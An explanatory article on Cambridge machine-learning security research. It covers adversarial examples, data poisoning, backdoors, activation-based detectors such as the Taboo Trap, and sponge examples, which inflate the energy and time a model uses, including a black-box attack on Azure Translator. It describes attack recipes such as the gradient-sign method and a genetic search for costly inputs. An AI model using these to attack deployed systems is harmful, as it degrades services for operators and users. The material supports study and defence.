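# Machine learning security research in the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's security group

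## What is the Cambridge security group, and what counts as an attack on machine learning?

The security group at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory studies how computer systems fail, especially when someone attacks them. Its members have worked on bank cards, microchips, communication protocols and online crime. From about 2018 several of them, led by Ross Anderson (1956–2024), turned to machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Working with hardware researchers in the same department and partners in Toronto and Oxford, they found inputs that make a model use far more energy than usual, text that looks ordinary to a reader but misleads a language system, and ways to corrupt a model while it learns. Their best-known result concerns model collapse, in which models degrade over generations when they are trained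 on the output of earlier models. *Nature* published it in July 2024, a few months after Anderson's death.

### From Needham to Anderson

The Computer Laboratory is the older and still common name of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. The department began in 1937 as the Mathematical Laboratory, according to the University's official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter. It became the Computer Laboratory in 1970 (Kuhn, 2016, *Renaming the department*).

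Its security research owes much to Roger Needham, who headed the Laboratory from 1980 until the mid-1990s. His wife, the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, records in the University of Cambridge's *Roger Needham* (2003) that in 1967 he had the idea of storing passwords under a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. A machine that keeps only the results can check a password without storing the password itself, which a thief could read. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that lets two computers on a network verify each other's identity. It forms the basis of the Kerberos login system, according to Microsoft, whose Cambridge research laboratory Needham later ran. In 1989 he, Mike Burrows and Martín Abadi published a logic for checking whether such protocols establish what their designers think they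 do.

That logic helped bring Anderson to Cambridge, as Stajano (2026), a former student and colleague, recounts in *Ross John Anderson*, a memoir for the Royal Society. In 1991 Anderson was about 35, a mathematician who had worked on cash-machine security for Barclays Bank and on prepayment electricity meters in South Africa. Needham gave him a copy of the report on the logic. Anderson used it to prove the security of his smartcard payment scheme, which helped him win a PhD place. When referees rejected some of his early papers on ciphers, Needham told him that great research takes a shovel and not tweezers, meaning that he should stop looking for small results in an area that hundreds of mathematicians had already worked on. Anderson became a lecturer in 1995 and a professor in 2003.

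The group's research has covered many areas of security. Markus Kuhn, whom Anderson had spotted online as a German undergraduate breaking encrypted pay-TV, set up a hardware laboratory. Sergei Skorobogatov developed ways of attacking microchips there, including using lasers to read their memory. Mike Bond broke the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor that was then the only device of its type certified at the highest level of tamper resistance, by exploiting the commands it offered to legitimate users. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which dates from 2015, collects records of spam, malware and underground forums for researchers elsewhere. The University of Cambridge also counts the CHERI project as part of its security research, and the project's protections against software flaws are starting to appear in commercial processors.

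These projects had no master plan. Stajano describes hand-picked people with separate interests, brought together under Needham's recipe of recruiting the best and letting them work on what excites them. They shared the maxim "good research comes from real problems", which Anderson attributes to the Laboratory in his *Curriculum Vitae* of September 2023.

### Security engineering

Anderson called his subject security engineering and defined it as "building systems to remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance". It covers the whole system, including the cipher, the clerk who handles the keys, the manager who cuts the budget, and the customer who pays when something breaks.

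His first well-known piece of research shows what he meant. In the early 1990s British bank customers were complaining of "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine transactions that they had not made, and the banks replied that their systems were secure. About 2,000 customers sued, and Anderson, then a first-year PhD student, served as their expert witness. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, reported that the designers of the machines had prepared for the wrong enemy. They had expected skilled codebreakers. Most of the frauds came from programming mistakes and bad management:

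- One small institution issued the same PIN to every customer because of a programming error. Nobody noticed for some time, because strict handling rules meant that no member of staff ever saw any PIN letter but their own.
- A large bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account. A thief could put somebody else's account number on their own card and withdraw the money with their own PIN.
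- A manager at another bank, hoping to cut costs, abolished the rule that two people must control unissued cards and PINs. Losses rose tenfold.

Anderson also listed the subtler technical weaknesses that worried the equipment makers. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as implementation failures. He drew on cases that had come to light, so his evidence can't give reliable rates for each type of fraud. But it does show that the banks' claim of infallible systems was false, and that strong encryption had not protected them.

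### How a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of machine learning security, write this function as $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input (such as the pixel values of a photograph) and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training is the search for weights that bring the outputs close to the right answers in a set of examples. A number called the loss measures how far off the outputs are.

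The training program searches by making small corrections. A toy network might have a single weight, which multiplies the input. If the weight is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the network outputs 6, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows, is $2 \times (6 - 10) \times 2 = -16$. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.01, the program therefore raises the weight from 3 to 3.16, which raises the output from 6 to 6.32. It then repeats the process with the next example.

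Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the program corrects all of them at once, usually after looking at a small batch of examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the batch, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the list of its gradients, one for each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the program normally draws the batches at random. When training ends, the developers fix the weights and use the model on new inputs, a stage called inference.

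Language models need one more step because networks work on numbers, not text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, single characters or punctuation marks. A word like "unbelievable" might become three tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives the sequence of numbers. Many language models generate their answers one token at a time, running the network again for each, so a longer answer takes more computation.

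All of this assumes that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble its training examples, or in statistical terms, that both come from the same distribution. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who breaks this assumption by altering either the training data or later inputs. Even without an adversary, a model can score very well on average and still be badly wrong on rare inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

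### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The cash-machine designers had got their threat model wrong. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling any system "secure", including a neural network, means little without one. A bank that is safe against codebreakers, for example, may still be vulnerable to its own clerks.

Most papers on attacking machine learning begin with what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has access to the model's internal weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker doesn't and can usually only send inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use "white-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and call the cases in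 between "gray-box". The weights matter because an attacker can use them to compute gradients. Companies ship compressed models inside smartphones, where an attacker may be able to extract them. An attacker who can't get the weights can often train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and develop the attack on that, because attacks often transfer from one model to another.

The best-known attack is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person sees nothing amiss. One simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is nearly training in reverse:

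$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss for input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. In the toy network above, the gradient with respect to the input is $2 \times (6 - 10) \times 3 = -24$, so the attacker would make the input slightly smaller. For a photograph, the method does this with every pixel, keeps only the direction of each change, and uses $\epsilon$ to cap its size. A change of that size in one pixel barely affects the loss, but thousands of them, all increasing it, add up. Papernot and colleagues report that a near state-of-the-art model for handwritten digits misread 89.4 percent of the images this method produced. An object-recognition model still got such images wrong after Alexey Kurakin and colleagues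 printed some and photographed the printouts.

Data poisoning means interfering with a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In early experiments, Battista Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40 percent of the training labels at random to degrade a simple two-way classifier, or about 30 percent if they chose which ones to flip. But Michael Kearns and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate as low as $\epsilon$ if an adversary may corrupt more than a share $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the examples at will. For 90 percent accuracy, that limit is roughly 9 percent of the data.

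An attacker who poisons a model may prefer to leave its general performance intact and plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Usually the attacker must be able to alter both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and later inputs, to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, especially when a company pays someone else to do the training.

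The remaining way to classify attacks is by the attacker's goal, and for this researchers borrowed three traditional properties from computer security. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as a model's weights or the medical records in its training set. Integrity means giving correct results. Availability means responding in time when needed. Adversarial examples and backdoors both attack integrity.

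Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that availability was "ill defined for a model in isolation" but made sense for the system around the model. Most of the availability attacks they knew of worked by spoiling the model's answers. According to Stajano, the undergraduate course Anderson created at Cambridge taught that availability and integrity matter more in practice than confidentiality. By 2025 the NIST taxonomy listed "energy-latency" attacks under availability, which require only the ability to send inputs to a model. The phrase also appears in the subtitle of a 2020 Cambridge paper.

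### The people and the papers

Anderson led the work and supervised several of the students who did it. Two of his doctoral students were Ilia Shumailov, first author of the papers on wasted energy, training order and model collapse, and Nicholas Boucher, who led the work on misleading text. Yiren Zhao was a doctoral student in the Laboratory who studied how to shrink neural networks to run on modest hardware. Robert Mullins, who works on computer architecture (the design of processors), belongs to the Laboratory but not to its security group. Nicolas Papernot, first author of the 2016 survey, was then at Pennsylvania State University and was at the University of Toronto when he co-wrote the later papers.

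Most of the main papers appear with one-line summaries on Anderson's home page, *Ross Anderson*, which the Laboratory has preserved. The dates below are when each paper was first made public.

- **2018:** *The Taboo Trap*, a way for devices with little energy to spare to detect adversarial examples.
- **2020:** *Sponge Examples*, on inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible.
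- **April 2021:** *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, on poisoning a model by changing only the order of its training examples.
- **June 2021:** *Bad Characters*, on changes to the encoding of text that a person can't see.
- **Autumn 2021:** *Trojan Source*, which applies similar tricks to the source code of programs.
- **2022:** *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, on backdoors that sit in a network's design instead of its weights.
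- **2022:** *Talking Trojan*, on how software makers responded to reports of the text-encoding flaws.
- **May 2023:** *The Curse of Recursion*, the first version of the model-collapse result.
- **July 2024:** *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the version in *Nature*.

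## How did the group come to work on neural networks?

The group came to neural networks through signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts patterns from sound, images and radio waves. In the 1990s Anderson and his students studied the stray radio signals that computers give off, which eavesdroppers can exploit, and showed that software as well as metal shielding could reduce them. They also attacked copyright marks, faint signals that a publisher hides in a picture, song or film to show who owns it. They broke almost all the marking schemes then in use, and their program Stirmark became the industry's standard test for new ones.

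An attacker can break a copyright mark by altering a picture so slightly that viewers notice nothing but software can no longer read the mark. Adversarial examples fool classifiers in much the same way. Anderson lists both ideas under the heading "Machine learning and signal processing", but he doesn't claim that one led directly to the other.

The group first used machine learning as a tool for attacks. It was interested in side channels, ways a device's physical behaviour reveals secret information. According to Anderson, the PIN Skimmer project showed that software on a phone can work out the owner's PIN by using the camera to track their face and the microphone to detect clicks as they type. Another project relied on sound alone. A phone screen, like a drum, sounds slightly different depending on where you tap it, so a hostile app could use two microphones to locate the taps and recover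 PINs and short words. A later version picked up the taps from a smart speaker up to half a metre away.

Bosch, the German maker of car parts and household appliances, largely funded the group's research on attacking the models themselves. Since 2016 Anderson had been working on how to maintain the software in cars and medical devices, which people keep for many years. Bosch was interested in robust machine vision, and Anderson wrote that the research it funded "led to much of the work on machine learning". The group's first three papers on neural networks all acknowledge partial support from Bosch's research foundation, and all deal with image classifiers on cheap devices with little computing power.

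### Do attacks survive compression?

Engineers often compress a neural network before putting it in a camera or a phone. One method is pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Earlier researchers had pruned eight-ninths of the weights of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. Another method is quantisation, which stores each number in fewer than the usual 32 bits. Yiren Zhao had helped build a tool that did both.

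Compression might protect a network by accident, if it changes the network enough that an attack on the original no longer works. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, set out three situations in which this would matter:

- The attacker buys a product, extracts the compressed network and attacks that same network.
- The attacker finds a public, full-size network and uses it to attack products whose makers compressed it.
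- The attacker extracts the compressed network from a cheap product and uses it to attack the hidden original, and through that the firm's other products.

As an example of the last case, they imagined an intelligence agency buying a household security camera to learn how to defeat a government model derived from the same network.

They experimented on a network with 431,000 weights that reads handwritten digits and one with 1.3 million weights that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. They compressed each network by different amounts, retrained it and tried three attacks. They chose attacks that transfer poorly between networks, to find a lower limit on the danger. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly nudges an image towards the nearest point where the network's answer changes, so the final alteration is very small. When they trained two digit networks that differed only in their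 random starting weights, 7 percent of the DeepFool images made for one also fooled the other, compared with 60 percent for the photograph networks.

Attacks mostly survived pruning. Adversarial images made on a moderately pruned network still fooled the original, and images made on the original worked only slightly less well on the pruned copy. Images made on a very heavily pruned network did not fool the original, but such networks had also lost much of their accuracy, so nobody would want to ship them. (The paper's conclusion gets this backwards, and says that attacks from heavily pruned models do work on the original.)

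Quantisation made little difference until the numbers shrank below 8 bits. At 4 bits the attacks became somewhat less effective. Zhao and colleagues put this down mainly to clipping, because a network with so few bits can't represent the unusually large internal values that an attacker often needs to produce. DeepFool was particularly affected because its changes were often too small to move a value from one permitted level to the next.

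This protection may be partly an illusion. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites work by Galloway and colleagues showing that quantisation causes gradient masking. The gradients are no longer useful to the attacker, so attacks that follow them fail, although other attacks may still succeed. The paper also notes that the Cambridge study covered only pruning, quantisation and a few gradient-based attacks.

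Later experiments on compression have produced conflicting results, according to the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023). But the finding about pruning has held up in at least one larger test. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) took adversarial images made on ResNet50, a much bigger classifier, and tried them on other families of networks and their pruned versions. Pruning made no significant difference to how well the attacks transferred. For a manufacturer, this means that one weakness can affect a whole product range. Zhao and colleagues compared this risk to Heartbleed, a software flaw that forced the owners of many unrelated systems to install fixes.

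### The Taboo Trap

If compression wouldn't stop these attacks, cheap devices needed another defence. Existing detectors often ran a second network to check the first one's inputs, which could take more computation than the classifier itself. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018) proposed training the classifier to detect attacks itself with almost no extra computation.

The method relies on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of a network computes and passes on to the next. An adversarial image often works by pushing some of these numbers unusually high. The designer sets the trap as follows:

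1. The designer runs the training images through the network and records the largest activation that each image produces in each layer.
2. For each layer $l$, the designer picks a limit $\alpha_l$, such as a chosen percentile of those recorded maximums.
3. The designer retrains the network with a penalty for breaking the limits. The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \sum_{n} f_t(A_n)$$

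where $A_n$ stands for all the activations that image $n$ produces, $f_t$ measures how far they break the limits, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

4. Once the network is in use, the device compares every activation with its limit. If any is too high, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the largest activation in some layer is usually between 3 and 8, and the designer sets the limit at 4. The designer then retrains the network to classify ordinary photographs while keeping that layer below 4. If an adversarial image drives an activation in that layer to 6, the alarm goes off.

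The limits work like a cryptographic key. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The method is public, but the designer can keep secret which activations have limits and what those limits are. A manufacturer could also train one version of a product for homes and another for industry, each with its own limits, so that an attack developed on the home version would fail on the industrial one.

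The table shows what share of the adversarial images that fooled the network also set off the alarm. With an $\epsilon$ of 1, the fast gradient sign method could turn a black pixel white. Projected gradient descent repeats that method in small steps.

| Attack | LeNet5 (digits) | M-CifarNet (photographs) | ResNet18 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 7% | 4% | 1% |
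| Fast gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.08$ | 73% | 30% | 91% |
| Fast gradient sign, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| Projected gradient descent | 63–64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool | 7–14% | 3% | 2–5% |

False alarms on clean images stayed below 1 percent in every case. The trap added no multiplications when the network was running, because it only compares numbers, which takes almost no work. On the digit network, the rival detector MagNet added 20 percent to the computation, and SafetyNet increased it more than twentyfold. Both were far better at catching images made with DeepFool, though. MagNet caught all of them, and the Taboo Trap caught 14 percent.

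The trap is good at catching crude attacks but misses most subtle ones. When the changes to the images were small ($\epsilon = 0.02$), M-CifarNet classified only 4 percent of the altered images correctly, and the alarm caught only 4 percent of those the model got wrong, so an attacker would nearly always succeed. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledged that iterative attacks could break their defence. They aimed only to stop low-effort attacks that someone could use against many devices at once.

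### Attackers who know about the trap

None of these attacks took the alarm into account, and detectors of adversarial examples have a poor record against attackers who do. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found ways past all of them. Some failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. Attackers usually beat a detector with an adaptive attack, which is designed to fool the detector as well as the network. An attacker who knew the Taboo Trap's limits could use the designer's own penalty to search for an image that changes the network's answer while keeping every activation below them.

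A few years later, *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* reported that adaptive attacks had since broken most detection methods, and argued that detectors therefore need mathematical guarantees. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gave a theoretical reason for pessimism about detection.

The Cambridge authors proposed changing the key to counter an attacker with full knowledge. They tried three sets of limits on the digit network. All three caught at least 94 percent of images from a strong fast gradient sign attack, but they caught 94, 92 and 61 percent of those from projected gradient descent. They concluded that a defender could choose different keys to block different adversaries. The results show that detection rates vary with the key, but not what happens when an attacker learns it.

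Later work at Innsbruck examined whether an attacker could learn such a key. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) had full access to a recently proposed network with a secret key, and extracted bits of the key "with relatively limited effort". Their abstract doesn't name the network, but it was probably the Taboo Trap, because that is the only defence of this kind cited in *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks*, the University of Innsbruck's description of a master's project that Pasquini supervised on the same question.

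If so, the key does little to protect a device that the attacker can take apart. A more modest hope is that a key stolen from one device won't help against another.

### A different key for each customer

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) had already tested this in *Sitatapatra*. They turned the limits into formulas so that designers could produce many different keys. One key required every activation $x$ to satisfy $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, and another required $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$. Activations in the networks they used are never negative, so the first key keeps them below about 0.28 and the second below about 10.9. They also added a "guard", which multiplies parts of each layer by random factors derived from the key. Networks with different keys therefore have different gradients, which makes an attack on one less likely to work on another.

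The system increased computation by 0.6 to 7.5 percent, depending on the network, and false alarms again stayed below 1 percent. The paper claims that the system detected more than 95 percent of all adversarial samples on ResNet18, the largest network tested, but its measurements support this only for the attack designed by Carlini and Wagner. Images made with projected gradient descent on one ResNet18 cut the accuracy of another, which had a different key, from about 94 percent to 61 percent, and the system detected fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

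The keys reduced the transfer of attacks between networks, but often only slightly. With the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.02$, a second ResNet18 classified 50 percent of the images correctly without keys and 59 percent with them. Keys gave less protection when they were too similar. The key $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$ sets a limit of about 0.22, close to the 0.28 above, and attacks made under it transferred almost unchanged to the network using the other key.

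An unexpected benefit was that an adversarial image often carried traces of the network that the attacker had used to make it. Cryptographers call this kind of identification traitor tracing. A pay-TV company, for instance, might use it to find out which customer's smartcard a pirate has copied. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of four keys belonged to the network used to make an image. It was right 72 percent of the time for fast gradient sign images, but only 40 percent when they mixed in two other attacks, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

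Shumailov and colleagues suggested that a manufacturer might give each bank its own key and divide its household cameras into several dozen families, each sharing a key, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards had done. A separate key for every cheap camera would have meant training a network for each one. They assumed that some devices would be compromised and wanted to limit how far the damage spread.

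The group then tried to strengthen the trap. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) describes a Certifiable Taboo Trap, which is guaranteed to detect adversarial changes of certain sizes, given an assumption about the data. Such a guarantee is a better answer to adaptive attacks than a high score against known attacks, but it doesn't cover changes outside those sizes.

### Games, solid objects and protected pictures

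The Taboo Trap work also led the group to reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards, such as points in a video game. Because the agent makes a long series of decisions, an attacker has an extra option. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* showed that an attacker can alter an agent's input now so that it misbehaves later. In this black-box attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model to predict what the agent will do next. Anderson suggested that some of these attacks could serve as time bombs. Another paper showed that moving a few points in a three-dimensional scan can change how a network classifies the scanned object, which might cause a self-driving car to misunderstand its surroundings.

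By 2020 the group was also asking whether an attacker could drain a device's battery instead of changing its answers, which led to sponge examples. It continued to work on images, and in 2021 David Khachaturov, Shumailov, Zhao, Papernot and Anderson published *Markpainting*. The CleverHans Lab, Papernot's group in Toronto, lists the paper among those from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

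Anderson had broken copyright marks in the 1990s, and with Markpainting he returned to them, this time to help the owners of pictures. An inpainter is a program that fills in a missing part of an image, and people can use one to erase a watermark or forge a scene. The owner makes a slight adversarial change to the picture before publishing it. If somebody then runs an inpainter over part of the picture, the change spoils the result and the tampering shows. Anderson wrote that the same technique could add copyright marks that would be "extremely difficult" for inpainters to remove.

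Similar methods have since become popular with artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. The best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, add small changes to pictures, meant to mislead a model during training. In 2025 Hanna Foerster of Cambridge and colleagues in Darmstadt and San Antonio published LightShed, which detects and removes these changes. Because the protection tools are public, an attacker can run them on ordinary pictures and train a network to recognise what they add.

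LightShed did not test Markpainting, which protects against editing rather than training. But an artist using either kind of protection has to choose it before publishing a picture and can't update copies that others have saved. An attacker can keep those copies until someone finds a way to remove the protection.

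## Can an input be designed to waste a model's time and energy?

Two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and electricity to process, and an attacker can search for the ones that take the most. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) named such inputs after sponges because they soak up energy. The attacker wants to delay the model's answer or drain a battery, whether or not the answer is right. This is an attack on availability, the property that a system responds in time.

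The weakness arises because engineers design chips and software to save energy on average, and those savings can disappear on unusual inputs. Shumailov and colleagues compared this to Spectre, a flaw in ordinary processors, which run faster by guessing what work will come next. Attackers learned to exploit those guesses to steal secrets.

### Where the extra work comes from

The energy $E$ that a chip uses is roughly

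$$E = (P_{\text{static}} + \alpha C V^2 f) \times t$$

where $P_{\text{static}}$ is the power it draws when idle, $C$ its electrical capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs has the most influence over $\alpha$, the share of the circuitry that is active, and $t$, the running time.

An attacker can raise $\alpha$ with an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network. Many networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero is unnecessary, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros when they move data to and from memory. The memory savings matter most. The Cambridge team assumed that fetching one number from memory takes 1,950 picojoules and multiplying two numbers takes 3.7.

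Language models give an attacker more opportunity to waste computation, because the amount of computation depends on the number of tokens. A typical English tokeniser splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into 4 tokens. A single typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia", raises the count to 7. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, becomes 16 tokens.

Extra tokens disproportionately increase the computation in an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. The layer compares every token with every token, so $n$ tokens require $n^2$ comparisons. Suppose 50 characters of ordinary English split into 12 tokens, which require 144 comparisons. If an attacker finds 50 characters that split into 50 tokens, the layer must make 2,500 comparisons, about 17 times as many. Computation in other parts of the model grows in proportion to the number of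 tokens, which is only about four times higher, so the total rises by less than 17 times.

Long outputs can take even more time and energy, because the model runs again for every token it writes. A translation model stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker, so an input that delays this marker keeps it running.

### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues considered a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker who can measure the time or energy each input takes, and a "blind" attacker who can measure neither and must reuse sponge examples that worked on another model.

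An attacker without the weights can use a genetic algorithm, which breeds better and better inputs:

1. The attacker starts with a pool of random sentences, usually 1,000 of them.
2. The attacker runs each sentence through the model and records the time or energy it takes.
3. The most expensive 10 percent become parents.
4. The attacker joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another, changes some words at random, and returns to step 2 with the new sentences.

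The search usually levelled off within 100 rounds. It soon began filling sentences with slashes, which break words into single characters. Joining halves of two parent sentences sometimes put two ordinary characters side by side, which wasted a slash, so the researchers had the program swap the halves at random. For images, each new picture took some of its pixels from one parent and the rest from the other. The group's later attacks on text encoding grew out of this work.

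An attacker who has the weights can run the same search but estimate the number of operations instead of timing the hardware. For images, such an attacker can also use gradients. The team used a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS to minimise

$$-\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of their squares. Minimising the negative pushes the activations up in all the layers at once.

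This is only an indirect way to remove zeros. A layer with activations 3, 0 and 4 scores 5. Changing the zero to 2 raises the score to about 5.4, but changing the 4 to 5 raises it to 5.8 and leaves the zero unchanged. The method also doesn't work directly on text, because an attacker can't change a character by a tiny amount and so has no gradient to follow.

### Thirtyfold on translation

The team measured energy use on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), and used a simulator to estimate it for a specialised chip. They tested RoBERTa, a model that classifies text, and several translation models. The table shows the GPU results for sponge examples that the genetic algorithm generated with access to the model's weights. Each figure is a multiple of the value for natural text of the same size.

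| Task | Input size | Random text, energy | Sponge, energy | Sponge, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Comparing two sentences | 50 | 1.9× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French (2014 model) | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (2016 model) | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
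| English to Russian (2019 model) | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The increase was close to thirtyfold for three of the four translation models, but only about twofold for two of the three classification tasks. Random text also took a lot of computation to process, because a tokeniser can't represent it efficiently. On the pronoun task, random text was about half as effective as a sponge example and required no search.

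Attackers didn't need a model's weights. Against an English-to-French model, searches that measured only time or energy worked about as well as searches with access to the weights, according to Shumailov and colleagues' conference slides. Blind attacks, which took no measurements from the target model, were much weaker. Sponge examples made for one English-to-German model raised the energy use of three other translation models by between 1.6 and 3.3 times, depending on the model and the hardware. For French and Russian, the increase in GPU energy was about the same as random text had caused in the main experiment.

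These figures are lower than the ones the team first announced. In June 2020 Shumailov and colleagues reported that energy use rose by "a factor of 10 to 200" for vision and language models. A summary that month in Schneier on Security's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* (2020) said that confusing inputs could slow language systems by more than 100 times. The revised paper of May 2021 gives a factor of about 30 for language models and describes the effect on vision as "less pronounced". The results also depend on the equipment. The team sometimes found that energy and delay differed by a factor of up to ten between two similar servers.

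### Six seconds for fifty characters

The team also attacked Microsoft's commercial Azure Translator service without knowing anything about the model behind it. They ran the genetic algorithm for 50 rounds on a pool of 500 inputs, each limited to 50 characters, guided only by the response time. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge example took 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, and Azure still gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

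The 6,000-fold figure compares the slowest response with an average one, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that energy use had also risen by a factor of thousands, but they could not measure it. Slow inputs sometimes became fast when the program sent them again, probably because Azure had stored the answers. Still, four runs in a row found very slow inputs, so a chance network delay is an unlikely explanation.

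The experiment took about 200,000 queries. The researchers paid for them, sent them one at a time and worked at night, when the data centre was easier to cool. They told Microsoft about the problem, and together they added sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation.

### Why images were harder

The attack had little effect on image classifiers. Software crops or scales each photograph to a fixed size, and the network then runs once, so the attacker can only try to reduce the number of zeros in the computation. In the simulator, sponge images took 1 to 3 percent more energy to process than natural photographs on seven well-known networks, a difference too small to measure reliably on a GPU.

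An attacker had little to gain from sponge images. On ResNet-18, a small classifier, skipping zeros saved about 13 percent of the energy for natural photographs and 10 percent for the best sponge images. Even removing every zero would have raised energy use by only about 15 percent. These figures don't support the June 2020 summary, which said the attack could "neutralize the performance improvements" of specialised chips.

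The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that could not reproduce the original image results and found an increase of at most about 3 percent. The 2021 paper also reports no more than about 3 percent, so the two studies disagree less than the failed reproduction suggests. The search may not be necessary. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) used pictures with plain, uniform surfaces to make simpler attacks that worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

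### A cut-off and its cost

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before releasing a model, the developer measures how much time or energy natural inputs take and sets a cut-off. If a request reaches the cut-off, the system stops processing it and returns an error.

The cut-off is hard to set. Suppose an average request uses 1 unit of energy and 99 percent of honest requests use less than 3. A cut-off of 3 would limit an attacker who could have used 30 units to 3, but one honest request in a hundred would fail. Raising the cut-off to 10 would let most of those requests through, but it would also let the attacker use 10 units. People who use technical terms, unusual names or misspelt words are the most likely to get errors, because their text splits into more tokens. The team did not measure how many honest requests a cut-off would reject.

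A cut-off is most useful when the attacker wants to drain a battery. It helps less in a self-driving car, which still lacks a result when the computation is cut off. For such cases the team recommended designing for the worst case and having a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane. They also warned that limiting the number of requests isn't enough, since each sponge example counts as a single request. In their conference slides they were less optimistic than in the paper, and concluded that it was "not clear how to defend" against the attack.

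### Planting the waste during training

A cut-off based on normal use also fails if an attacker has already changed what is normal. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this by interfering with training. The attacker might be a contractor who trains the model, or one of many participants who contribute updates to a shared one. The attacker makes the network produce fewer zeros while keeping its answers accurate, so every later input, including those from honest users, takes more time and energy to process.

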